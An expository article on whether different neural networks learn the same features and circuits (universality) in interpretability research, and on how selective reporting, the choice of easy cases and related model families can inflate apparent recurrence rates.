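# Selection Effects and the Assumption of Universality in Neural Network Interpretability

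## What universality means in interpretability research

Universality is the claim that different neural networks learn similar internal parts when trained on similar tasks. The claim is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine the inside of a trained network to work out how it computes its output. If the claim holds, researchers who understand a mechanism in one network can expect to find it in others, rather than having to start over with each new network.

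### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through successive layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up and passes on a single number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Nobody decides in advance what an individual neuron will respond to, so researchers have to find out, for instance by collecting the inputs that produce its highest activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field from November, illustrates the simplest case with a neuron whose activation is high for the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise.

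A feature is a property of the input that some neuron or direction inside a network responds to. In the example above, the feature is the word "blue". Features and neurons usually don't match one to one. InceptionV1, an image classifier, contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A single feature can also be spread over many neurons. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a combination of neurons in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on mentions or pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers call such a combination, with a fixed share for each neuron, a direction.

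A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together carry out a computation. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars. Its incoming weights show that it does this by responding to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and windows in the upper part.

Since features and neurons match so poorly, much recent work relies on a tool called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, small network that learns to rewrite the activity of the first as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

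x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here x is the list of a layer's activations on one input, b is a constant, each d is a direction from the dictionary and each f is the strength of that direction on this input. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model and got a dictionary of 4,096 entries. One responds to Arabic script, and several respond to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits.

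An entry in the dictionary is a latent, and researchers usually treat it as only a candidate feature because the list of latents changes with the tool. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 in a dictionary of 512 entries and three in a dictionary of 4,096. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four meanings of "feature" in the literature: a neuron, a direction, a dictionary entry and a component of a circuit. Two papers can therefore both report that features recur when they have counted different objects.

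The last term is the random seed, the number that determines the random weights a network has when training starts. Training again with the same design and data but a different seed produces a second network that performs about as well as the first. However, there is no particular reason to expect the fortieth neuron in a layer to do the same thing in both networks. Sparse autoencoders also have seeds, so training them on the same network with different seeds can produce different dictionaries.

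### The claim in 2020

Researchers had discussed "convergent learning" in neural networks for some years before *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave universality its current form in interpretability research. The essay makes three claims, which it describes as deliberately speculative: features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The format comes from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. The essay points out that Schwann's third claim was badly wrong, but Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state a strong claim even if it might prove wrong.

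Their evidence for universality came from two families of features. Each curve detector responds to curved lines and edges at a particular angle, and together the family covers the full circle. High-low frequency detectors respond to patches with fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps to find an object's outline against a blurred background. The essay shows both families in four different image classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). The authors had also seen a couple of low-level features form in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet pictures, and in plain networks they trained from scratch.

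Olah and colleagues made a thorough case that a curve detector in a single network really detects curves. They gave seven lines of argument, including tests on synthetic curves and a version of the circuit with every weight set by hand. Their evidence that the same features form in different networks was much weaker, and they called it anecdotal because they had not yet put enough work into comparing models. They said better evidence would require characterising several features, showing that those features form in many models, and showing that the weights between them have the same structure. Correlated activity would not be enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies are different features even though they are active on many of the same photographs.

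"Zoom In" suggests that universality is probably true, and that research on circuits could survive if it is not. But it leaves open whether its low-level features are "the exception or the rule". Its two examples, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, sit in the early layers of vision models. Agreement is least surprising there, since researchers already accepted that the first layer of such models learns much the same edge-like filters every time. Recurring curve detectors are therefore weak evidence for universality in later layers, and even weaker evidence for it in language models.

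### Four senses of the word

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four possible meanings of "similar features and circuits".

- Functional universality concerns behaviour: whether two networks, or parts of them, give the same output for the same input. Two language models that always predict the same next word would be an example.
- Algorithmic universality concerns the steps in between. Networks that learn to sort strings might all arrive at the same sorting algorithm, or at several.
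- Representational universality concerns the information that a network holds, for instance whether every language model keeps track of how far into the text it is.
- Implementation universality concerns individual components, such as whether each model has a neuron specialised for French text.

Networks can be alike in one of these senses but not another. Two networks can sort equally well by different methods, or hold the same information about position while no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other. Olah and colleagues' curve detectors are evidence of implementation universality, as is Gurnee and colleagues' main finding that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had close counterparts across language models that were identical except for their random seed.

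Gurnee and colleagues add that each of the four is usually a matter of degree. Two components can be formally identical, or they can share little more than a general pattern. The degree of similarity also depends on whether the networks differ in seed, size, design, training data or training objective. They take a change of seed to be the smallest of these differences, so agreement between seeds gives a rough upper limit on the agreement to expect across larger changes. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, observes, however, that researchers mostly treat universality as one yes-or-no question, and finds different answers when it splits the question up.

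### Weak and strong universality

Researchers also distinguish between strong and weak versions of the claim. As *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) defines them, strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, while weak universality means that models share common principles but implement them in features and circuits that are to some extent arbitrary.

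Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One such task is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. A network can solve it by turning each number into a rotation, combining the two rotations and reading off the result. This works at many frequencies, since the step from one number to the next can be one 113th of a full turn, or two, or three. For other groups, a fixed set of matrix representations replaces the frequencies. They found that networks of different designs consistently learned this algorithm, but varied in which representations they used, how many they used and the order in which they learned them, even between random seeds. They took this as compelling evidence for the weak version of universality and against the strong one. The tasks are tiny and the possible representations are known in advance, which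 makes the result unusually clear but also hard to extend to a large language model.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a broad review by Bereska and Gavves (2024), adopted nearly the same definitions and reported evidence for the weak version but not the strong one. For this conclusion, they cite the study of small networks by Chughtai and colleagues.

In their survey of November 2026, Barez and colleagues reach a similar-sounding conclusion, that the weak version has support and the strong version has less, but they define the two versions differently. They use weak universality to mean that models converge on algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, and strong universality to mean that internal representations converge on a common form. As support for the weak version they list attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models, and they cite *Zoom In*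 among other works. Under the definitions of 2023 and 2024, a feature that recurred across models would have counted towards the strong version. Some of the apparent agreement between 2023 and 2026 therefore comes from using the same terms with different meanings.

To assess the strong version, the survey relies mainly on scores that compare whole layers, and it calls recent results of this kind fragile. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as models grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that size alone raises the usual scores in two ways. Wide layers look somewhat alike even when they are unrelated, and deep networks offer more pairs of layers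 to compare, from which researchers tend to report the best. To correct for this, they shuffled one model's inputs to remove any real correspondence and measured how high the scores still went. After the correction, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compares which items an image model and a language model place closest together. When the neighbours were drawn from 1,024 images and captions, the two models shared 13.5 percent of each item's ten nearest neighbours. When they were drawn from 15 million, the models shared 0.8 percent. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model represent broad categories similarly but arrange the details differently.

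Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree because their tests differ in strength, and that the correction can remove a trend when applied to the best pair of layers. In one family of language models, it turned a clear rise with model size into a fall. The rise remained at fixed layers, so they regard global convergence as an open question. It is therefore fair to call strong universality less supported, but not refuted. A score for a whole layer does not show how many of its features have a counterpart elsewhere.

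### Reported features and all features

The recurrence rate is the share of a specified set of features that have a counterpart in another network, so it depends on which features are in the set. The set might contain only the features that researchers have chosen to name and describe in print, such as curve detectors, or it might contain every feature that their method found. The two rates may differ, because whatever makes a feature likely to be published, such as being easy to recognise or having been seen before, may also make it likely to recur.

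Bricken and colleagues raised this point about their own work. Every feature they had studied in detail, including the ones for Arabic script and base64, also appeared in a second model trained with a different seed. "But is this true for typical features in our model?" they asked. To find out, they took every latent in the dictionary, not only the ones they had chosen to study, and found the latent in the second model whose activations correlated with it best. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons and 0.91 for the Arabic feature. The typical latent therefore had a fairly good match, though a weaker one than the Arabic feature had, and the two models shared their design and their data. The result also depends on the dictionary, since "all features" here means all the entries in one dictionary of one size.

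If reported features recurred more often than features overall, the literature would overstate universality, but universality would not necessarily be false. Suppose nine in ten reported features recur but only half of all features do. A reader of the papers would expect far too much recurrence, but half of the network's features would still have counterparts. Measurement, like selection, can cause overstatement, and the scores that Gröger and colleagues corrected are probably an example.

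Universality is hard to disprove, because researchers need to find networks that were trained alike but learned different things, using a comparison that would detect a match if there were one. Zhong and colleagues claimed in 2023 that networks trained on the same modular addition problem had learned entirely separate circuits, but *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) finds a shared geometry in them and concludes that universality may be true.

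Often, though, nobody tests the claim. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) wanted to check what Anthropic had reported about features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They had no access to that model's internals, so they worked on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and assumed that their results would be indicative for Claude. They state this assumption openly and call it widespread in the field. It may well be correct. But they found that changing a feature's strength in Llama has erratic effects on the model's output, and this finding applies to Claude only if the two models are alike in this respect, which an experiment on Llama alone cannot establish.

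## How selective reporting raises the apparent rate of recurrence

If researchers are more likely to report a feature that recurs than one that doesn't, published features will recur more often than features in general, even if every report is accurate. The size of the effect depends on the true recurrence rate, r, and the reporting ratio, k, which is how many times more likely researchers are to report a recurring feature than a non-recurring one.

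### From the true rate to the reported rate

Suppose a network has 1,000 features and 300 of them have a counterpart in a second network, so r is 0.30. Researchers report 20 percent of the recurring features (60) and 5 percent of the others (35), so k is 4. A reader of the papers will find that 60 of the 95 reported features recur, or about 63 percent, which is more than twice the true rate.

For the general case, let q be the probability that researchers report a non-recurring feature. They report a recurring one with probability kq. Recurring features that reach print then make up a share kqr of all features, and non-recurring features that reach print make up a share q(1 − r). The rate among reported features, R, is kqr divided by the sum of these two shares, and q cancels:

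R = kr / (kr + 1 − r)

The amount of unreported work therefore doesn't by itself change the apparent rate of recurrence. If the researchers had reported 2 percent and 0.5 percent instead, they would have published a tenth as many features, and the reader would still have arrived at 63 percent.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

R / (1 − R) = k × r / (1 − r)

In the example, the true odds are 3 to 7 and the reported odds are 12 to 7. Odds are convenient because several decisions determine whether a reader sees a feature, and the preferences at each step multiply. Suppose researchers are twice as likely to put a feature into a draft if it recurs, and twice as likely to keep it in the final version. These two modest-looking preferences raise the odds from 3:7 to 6:7 and then to 12:7, so the reported rate is again 63 percent.

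For a given k above 1, the gap between R and r is largest when r equals 1/(1 + √k), where it is (√k − 1)/(√k + 1). With k = 4, the largest gap is about 33 percentage points, which occurs when a third of all features recur and two thirds of reported features do. There is no inflation if k = 1, or if researchers score every feature and publish every score, because they then don't choose which results to report. If researchers find a failure to recur more newsworthy than a success, k is below 1 and the published rate is too low.

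### Working backwards from a published rate

Solving the formula for r gives the true rate behind a published one:

r = R / (R + k(1 − R))

Suppose 90 percent of the features reported in a literature recur (again an invented figure). The true rate of recurrence is about 69 percent if k = 4 and about 47 percent if k = 10.

Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta‐analyses*, use the same correction for studies that pool earlier results. They call the ratio η and count each disfavoured result η times to make up for those that were never published. If 18 of 20 published features recur and the ratio is 4, the two failures count as eight, and the rate of recurrence falls from 90 percent to 69 percent (18 of 26). *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) uses the same ratio in its simulated literatures, where every significant positive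 result is published and one in η of the rest.

Since nobody knows η in practice, Mathur and VanderWeele vary it and ask how large it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In their setting, sometimes no amount of this bias could explain the result away, because the disfavoured studies still point in the same direction when pooled separately. This can't happen with recurrence rates, because the disfavoured features are by definition the ones that don't recur. For a published recurrence rate of 90 percent, k would have to be 9 to bring the true rate down to one half, and a large enough k can push the estimate as close to zero as one likes.

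The correction also doesn't work when a paper reports no failures, since ten times zero is still zero. This can easily happen with a small set. If 70 percent of features recur and k = 10, a set of 20 reported features will contain no failures about 43 percent of the time.

Published findings alone therefore cannot determine r, because the published rate, R, depends on both r and k. A field in which 90 percent of features recur and researchers report evenhandedly would have the same published rate as a field in which 47 percent recur and k is 10. More papers of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of R but would not help distinguish between these fields.

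Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, show, however, that systematic replications are enough to recover the ratio. The same argument applies to features. Suppose researchers check the reported features in a second network and later in a third, and that the two networks are interchangeable. Without selection, features that match only in the second network should be about as common among the reported features as those that match only in the third. If researchers preferred to report features that had matched in the second network, the second-only features will outnumber the third-only ones by a factor of k. This comparison works only if somebody published some features that failed in the second network. The result in that network must also be what influenced reporting, which is often not the case.

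### Selection on a related property

The published rate can also rise when researchers select on something that merely goes along with recurrence, such as being easy to describe.

In another invented example, 400 of 1,000 features are easy to describe, and 60 percent of these recur. Of the 600 that are hard to describe, 10 percent recur. In total, 300 features recur, so the true rate is 30 percent, as before. If researchers publish only a random selection of the easy features, the published rate will be 60 percent, double the true rate, even though they did not check a second network before deciding what to publish. The reporting ratio is 3.5, because 80 percent of recurring features are easy to describe, compared with 23 percent of non-recurring ones. Measurements are needed to determine whether real features show this link between ease of description and recurrence.

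This kind of selection differs from selection on recurrence itself in three ways. It can raise the published rate only as far as the rate among easy features, here 60 percent, whereas researchers who discard failures can reach 100 percent. Reporting failures doesn't correct it, since the researchers in the example could publish every failed match for every feature they described and the rate would still be 60 percent. The comparison of second-only and third-only features wouldn't reveal it either. Easy features are as likely to match in one network as in the other, so the two groups would be equally large and k would appear to be 1.

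The 60 percent figure is correct for features that are easy to describe, but applying it to the whole network is a mistake.

### Three rates from one set of features

Selection also affects how likely researchers should expect a known feature to be to recur in another model. Suppose half of all features match in any other model with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, independently for each model.

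Suppose half of a model's 1,000 features match in another model 90 percent of the time, and the rest match 10 percent of the time. In a second model, 450 of the first half and 50 of the second half will match, for an overall recurrence rate of 50 percent. If a researcher reports only the 500 features that matched, the recurrence rate of those features in the second model is 100 percent. In a third model, 405 of the 450 and 5 of the 50 match, so the rate for the same 500 features is 82 percent.

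- 50 percent answers the question of how likely a typical feature is to have a counterpart in another model. It is the figure that bears on universality.
- 100 percent only describes how the researcher chose the features. It would have been 100 percent whatever the true rate was.
- 82 percent answers the question of how likely a feature already found in two models is to turn up in a third. Someone who wants to reuse a known feature on a new model should care about this one.

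The 82 percent is higher than the overall rate because the first match left mostly features that recur easily. If every feature had matched with probability 0.5, the third model would have given 50 percent too. The 82 percent is easy to mistake for the overall rate because it is a real result on fresh data. The effect grows with each success, and under these assumptions, features that have matched in three other models will match in the next one about 90 percent of the time. Olah and colleagues showed their curve detectors in four image classifiers, so finding them in a fifth would be good evidence about curve detectors but very little evidence about the average feature.

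Follow-up tests of this kind can't measure reporting bias either. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (2022) shows that, for ordinary experiments, the replication rate of significant results is the same whether journals publish all insignificant results or none. Likewise, the 82 percent doesn't depend on whether anyone reported the 500 features that failed to match, because nobody follows them up.

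### The file-drawer problem

Other sciences have dealt with selective reporting for decades. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the problem in his 1979 paper *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. Researchers tend to leave null results, which are not statistically significant, unpublished in a drawer. Rosenthal's extreme case was a field with no real effects, in which journals contain the 5 percent of studies that reached significance by chance and the drawers contain the other 95 percent. Readers can't tell how many studies went unpublished.

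Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to code about 100,000 political science articles and measure how one-sided the record is. Among articles with statistical results, 94 percent reported a significant finding in the abstract and about 2 percent reported only null ones. Nobody has counted how many null results researchers get in the first place, so the estimate of selection rests on assumptions. They assumed that three quarters of tested hypotheses are true and that a test detects a true effect a quarter of the time, so 80 percent of tests should come out null. On this and similar assumptions, they estimated that significant results are 10 to 100 times more likely to appear than null results.

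Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers, has a list of every study it funded. In *Knowledge Production Processes*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023) asked applicants what had happened to their projects. The table covers 61 funded studies with a significant main result and 46 without.

| Stage | Significant | Null | Ratio |
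|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers wrote a paper | 91.8% | 71.7% | 1.28 |
| Researchers submitted the paper, if written | 100% | 78.8% | 1.27 |
| A journal accepted the paper, if submitted | 82.1% | 80.8% | 1.02 |
| All stages together | 75.4% | 45.7% | 1.65 |

The ratios multiply, as in the two-stage example above. Almost all of the selection came from researchers who never wrote up or submitted their null results. Editors treated papers with null results about the same as other papers, so counting rejected manuscripts would not have revealed the problem. In the previous decade, which *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014) covers, the ratio in the same programme was about 3, so these habits can change.

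Many results can go unreported without k being high. Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Publication Bias*, traced over 5,000 hypotheses that economists had registered before running their trials. After eight or nine years, 58 percent had no public result. Of the available results, 64 percent were null, and when the team persuaded researchers to supply some of the missing ones, the new results had the same mix. This fits a small q and a k near 1, at least for the recovered results, which were a minority of those missing. Bergman and Chowanajin (2026), in *Characterizing the File Drawer*, looked for trials that had not been written up, of programmes that send parents messages about their children's schooling, and found that researchers wrote up null results on test scores at high rates.

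The ratio k varies widely between fields. Andrews and Kasy estimate it at over 30 for experimental economics and psychology and at about 3 for studies of minimum wages, while in research on deworming, nonsignificant results may even be favored. If 90 percent of published features recur, a ratio of 1.65 implies a true rate of 85 percent and a ratio of 30 implies 23 percent. All of these ratios concern significant results in social science, so they only roughly indicate the plausible range, and k still needs to be measured in interpretability.

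### Study designs that remove the selection

The most direct remedy is to score every feature. Where that is impractical, a random sample does nearly as well. A sample of 200 features from a dictionary has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is small compared with the biases above. The sample has to be drawn from all the features, and it has to keep any that nobody can describe.

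Cases that are hard to test can drop out of a sample, even a randomly chosen one. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) set out to replicate claims from randomly chosen papers. Teams completed replications for 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers, depending on which studies were feasible and who was available. Psychology's share rose from 25 percent of the eligible papers to 35 percent of those replicated. A study of features could lose cases in the same way if, for instance, some latents activate too rarely to compare. The safest approach is to report bounds. If 96 of 160 testable features match and another 40 can't be tested, the rate for all 200 is between 48 and 68 percent.

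Researchers also need to fix the matching rule before they see any matches. The rule includes the measure of similarity, the threshold, the data and the set of candidate counterparts. The replication project applied thirteen accepted definitions of a successful replication and got success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. Part of the spread arose because some definitions could be applied to only some of the papers, but a researcher who chose a definition after seeing the results could still have reported very different success rates. Fixing a rule in advance prevents the results from influencing the choice, though the rule may still be a bad one.

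Finally, researchers should hold back some models for the test. Any model they used to find the features, choose among them or tune the threshold will tend to agree with the others, because they made those choices after seeing its results. In the three-rates example, testing on a fresh model lowers the figure from 100 to 82 percent. Lowering it to 50 percent also requires a random sample of features, because the original features were chosen for having matched before.

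None of this works if the results are never published. One solution is the registered report, where a journal reviews the plan and commits to publication before the results exist. Briggs and colleagues cite a comparison in psychology in which 96 percent of standard articles had positive results but only 44 percent of registered reports did. Some of that difference may come from which researchers use registered reports or which questions they study. Posting a public list of the sampled features before any matching would be easier. The economists' registry shows that researchers may still leave half of such a list unreported, but readers would know how much was missing.

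Mathur and VanderWeele (2019), in *Estimating publication bias in meta-analyses*, suggest that pooling at least 40 studies and including their non-headline results may remove much of the publication bias. Researchers could do something similar with existing interpretability papers by counting every feature in the appendices and released dictionaries, including those not shown in figures.

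## Choosing which features and which models to study

Selection starts when researchers decide which features to look for and in which models, before they have results to report. They may search directly for features that recur across models, check new models for a feature they already know, or study a mechanism that any language model would need. Each of these choices favours features that recur.

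### Searching for recurrence

Gurnee and colleagues investigated whether features are universal and also used universality to search for important ones. They reasoned that if important features form in every network, a good way to find them is to "look for that which is universal". They also expected neurons that recur across networks to be more likely to respond to a single thing, and so to be easier to interpret.

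They worked mainly with replications of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, in two sizes. Each size came in five versions with different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the models and correlated the activations of every neuron in the first version with those of every neuron in the other four. Each neuron i then received a score, its excess correlation:

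ϱᵢ = ¼ Σₘ [ maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxⱼ ρ̄(i, j) ]

Here m runs over the four other versions, j runs over the neurons of version m, and ρ is the correlation between two neurons. The second term repeats the calculation with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer of m, to show how good the best match would be if individual neurons had no special role. For example, a neuron would score 0.6 if its best matches averaged 0.8 with neurons and 0.2 with random mixtures.

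Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5, though they noted that no threshold is principled. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or 1.27 percent (the paper prints 1.23). In GPT2-small, 4.16 percent passed, compared with only 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M, which is roughly the same size. Model size alone therefore can't explain the differences, though Gurnee and colleagues suggested that the share might fall as models grow.

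They then examined the neurons above the threshold and sorted many of them into families. The most common kind responds to a particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, they found a neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that start with it. Other neurons respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, to plurals or to a topic such as places in Canada.

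Only neurons that recurred could enter this catalogue, so its reporting ratio is infinite. It leaves out the other 98.7 percent of neurons in GPT2-medium, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their focus "ignores the vast majority of overall network computation". But they also published the total number of neurons they examined, so readers can see how rare recurrence is by this measure. Some of their other results cover every neuron. In all five versions of GPT2-medium, neurons that promote a particular set of next words become more common after the network's halfway point, and neurons that suppress such a set become more common near the end. The versions therefore share an overall arrangement, even though few individual neurons have close counterparts.

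Later papers don't always report the share of neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found to be universal. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives it as "only 1-5%" and adds that polysemantic neurons may have hidden some universal features. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) cite the study as support for "shared representational scaffolding" but leave the figure out of their summary of earlier work. They do report their own count. Three quarters of the way through training, 5.7 percent of neurons in GPT-2 Small passed the threshold of 0.5, compared with 11.3 percent at 0.4 and 2.4 percent at 0.6. Barez and colleagues discuss universality without mentioning the earlier count. Three papers are too few to establish a pattern, but readers of the last two would not learn that most neurons in the original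 study had no close counterpart.

### Scanning for a known signature

A different approach is to take a mechanism found in one model and look for it in others. The best-known example concerns attention heads, the components of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head divides its attention among the tokens so far, in shares that add up to one.

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" appears and then "Mrs" appears again, the head makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word. This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the position after it. The second, which is the induction head itself, attends to the position after an earlier copy of the current token and copies the token there.

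Researchers at Anthropic first described this circuit in small two-layer models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for it in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Tracing the weights was too difficult in the larger models, so they defined an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and it must make that token more likely to be predicted next. Their prefix-matching score measures the first condition as the average share of attention that the head gives to the right token. Because the sequence is random, a model can't score well by memorising common phrases.

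High-scoring heads appeared in every model with more than one layer, in a narrow window early in training. Ordinary one-layer models had none, which fits the theory that the circuit needs two layers. This is strong evidence that induction heads recur but, as with the curve detectors, little evidence about whether the average mechanism does. A scan also misses any mechanism that a new model has and the old one lacked, because nobody has defined a score for it.

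Olsson and colleagues give several examples of what their score can miss or confuse:

- GPT-2 appears to have a second kind of induction head, which finds the right token by calculating its position. It behaves in the same way, so a behavioural score would count it as the same thing.
- In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attend to the right token but make it less likely. The prefix-matching score alone would pass them.
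- One six-layer model has a head that isn't an induction head, yet removing it has an effect similar to undoing the change in predictions that occurs when induction heads form. The researchers don't know what it does.

They noticed the last of these because they had removed the heads of their small models one at a time and measured the effect. They had no such results for their full-scale models, so they could have missed an important head of an unknown kind there.

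Even a head that fits the signature may do more than the signature describes. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported replacing the attention pattern of induction heads in two-layer models with a simple rule based on exact matches. The rule recovered only about 65 percent of the heads' contribution to the model's predictions.

### Mechanisms that any model would need

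Researchers can also select for mechanisms that recur across models without checking a second model, by picking one so useful that every model should have it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied heads that attend to the previous token, partly because even small models should have them. These heads are simple, and the previous word obviously helps to predict the next one.

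Trott used Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, which includes models trained from nine random seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, Trott gave all 36 models the same English stories and measured the average share of attention that each head placed on the previous token.

Strong attention to the previous token emerged at a very consistent time, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95 percent of the variation. The average correlation was 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes, but any two curves that start low, rise and then level off will correlate strongly. The shared starting point is better evidence of consistent timing. Larger models developed previous-token heads slightly earlier and reached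 slightly higher peaks.

The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in the third layer for some seeds and the fourth for others, and positions varied even more between models of different sizes. So even for a mechanism chosen as a favourable case, whether it counts as recurring depends on which of its properties have to match. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

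Trott presents the experiment as a minimum test, reasoning that if findings generalise at all, they should do so here. That is a good reason to choose an easy case, but it also means that success is only weak evidence that findings generalise to harder ones. Choosing an easy case indirectly selects for recurrence, as does preferring features that are easy to describe.

Some well-known examples of universality also overlap. A head that attends to the previous token usually supplies the first half of the induction circuit, so listing previous-token heads and induction heads as two separate successes for universality partly counts the same finding twice.

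### A few families of models

Researchers need a model's weights to study its internals, and a few open families supply most of the examples here. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, covers GPT-2 Small and one model each from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. The researchers chose these models partly for their prominence in the field, and they note that GPT-2 Small may work differently from larger models trained on more data. Gurnee and colleagues found that replications of this much-studied model had over three times the share of universal neurons found in the other two models they studied.

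Existing tools are one reason for this concentration. *Pando* (2026), a test of interpretability methods, trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a model chosen for its speed and because sparse autoencoders and circuit-tracing software already existed for it. *From Insight to Action* (2026) used public autoencoders for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 but had to train its own for Qwen3. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) chose Gemma-3-12B partly because ready-made autoencoders existed for it, though it also checked its main findings on a Llama and a Qwen model.

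The number of models in a study can therefore be much larger than the number of separate origins. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how models count characters, covers 12 models, four each from Qwen, Gemma and Llama. Six of the 12 are instruction-tuned versions of the other six. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which studies behaviour rather than internals, has 41 models in its main sample but only five families. These two examples don't establish how common the problem is.

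### How language models are related

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, start from the observation that developers make most new language models from existing ones, by reusing their weights or training data. To trace these relationships, they adapted a method from population genetics. They gave models the beginnings of short passages and sampled the next token many times. The similarity of two models is

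S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

where P₁ and P₂ are the shares of samples in which each model continues a passage with a given token, and the sums run over all passages and tokens. S is 1 if the two models have the same distribution of continuations and 0 if they never produce the same one.

Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models. It reproduced the correct family tree for five models from the Mistral family whose history they knew, and it grouped most of the other models by family. However, it mixed together OPT, Pythia and Falcon, which come from different organisations. Yax and colleagues note that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models had all trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. If that explains the mixing, shared data can make models alike even when none of them descends from another.

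Other researchers test for common ancestry by comparing weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examines 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 share an origin, and the test detected all 69. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared more than 110 pairs and could distinguish models with a common base, models from the same series and models of independent origin.

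Models with unrelated weights still aren't guaranteed to be independent, because developers can train one model to imitate another's outputs, which is called distillation. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) proposes a method that correctly treats distilled models as having no common ancestry with their teachers. But *TokenPrint* (2026) reports that distillation moved a Llama-based model measurably closer to its teacher, even though the two shared no weights. A researcher comparing features in the two models would need to allow for this effect.

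Public records don't reliably show which models are related. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that over 60 percent of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, list no parent, and that nobody verifies the entries that exist. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which maps 2 million models on the site, treats two sizes of Qwen1.5 as separate families because each has its own entry as a base model. Researchers can do better with the methods above, and *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes detecting shared families as a problem that existing methods already handle well.

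### Why related models count for less

Anthropologists and linguists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889 about comparisons between cultures. Two societies may share a custom because one learned it from the other or because both inherited it, and languages may share features for the same reasons. *Computational Typology* (2025) discusses the proposed rule that languages which only use suffixes put words like "in" after the noun. If many languages that fit the rule descend from one ancestor, they are not separate confirmations of it. In biology, Joseph Felsenstein showed in 1985 that treating related species as independent makes results look more significant than they are, as *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) recounts.

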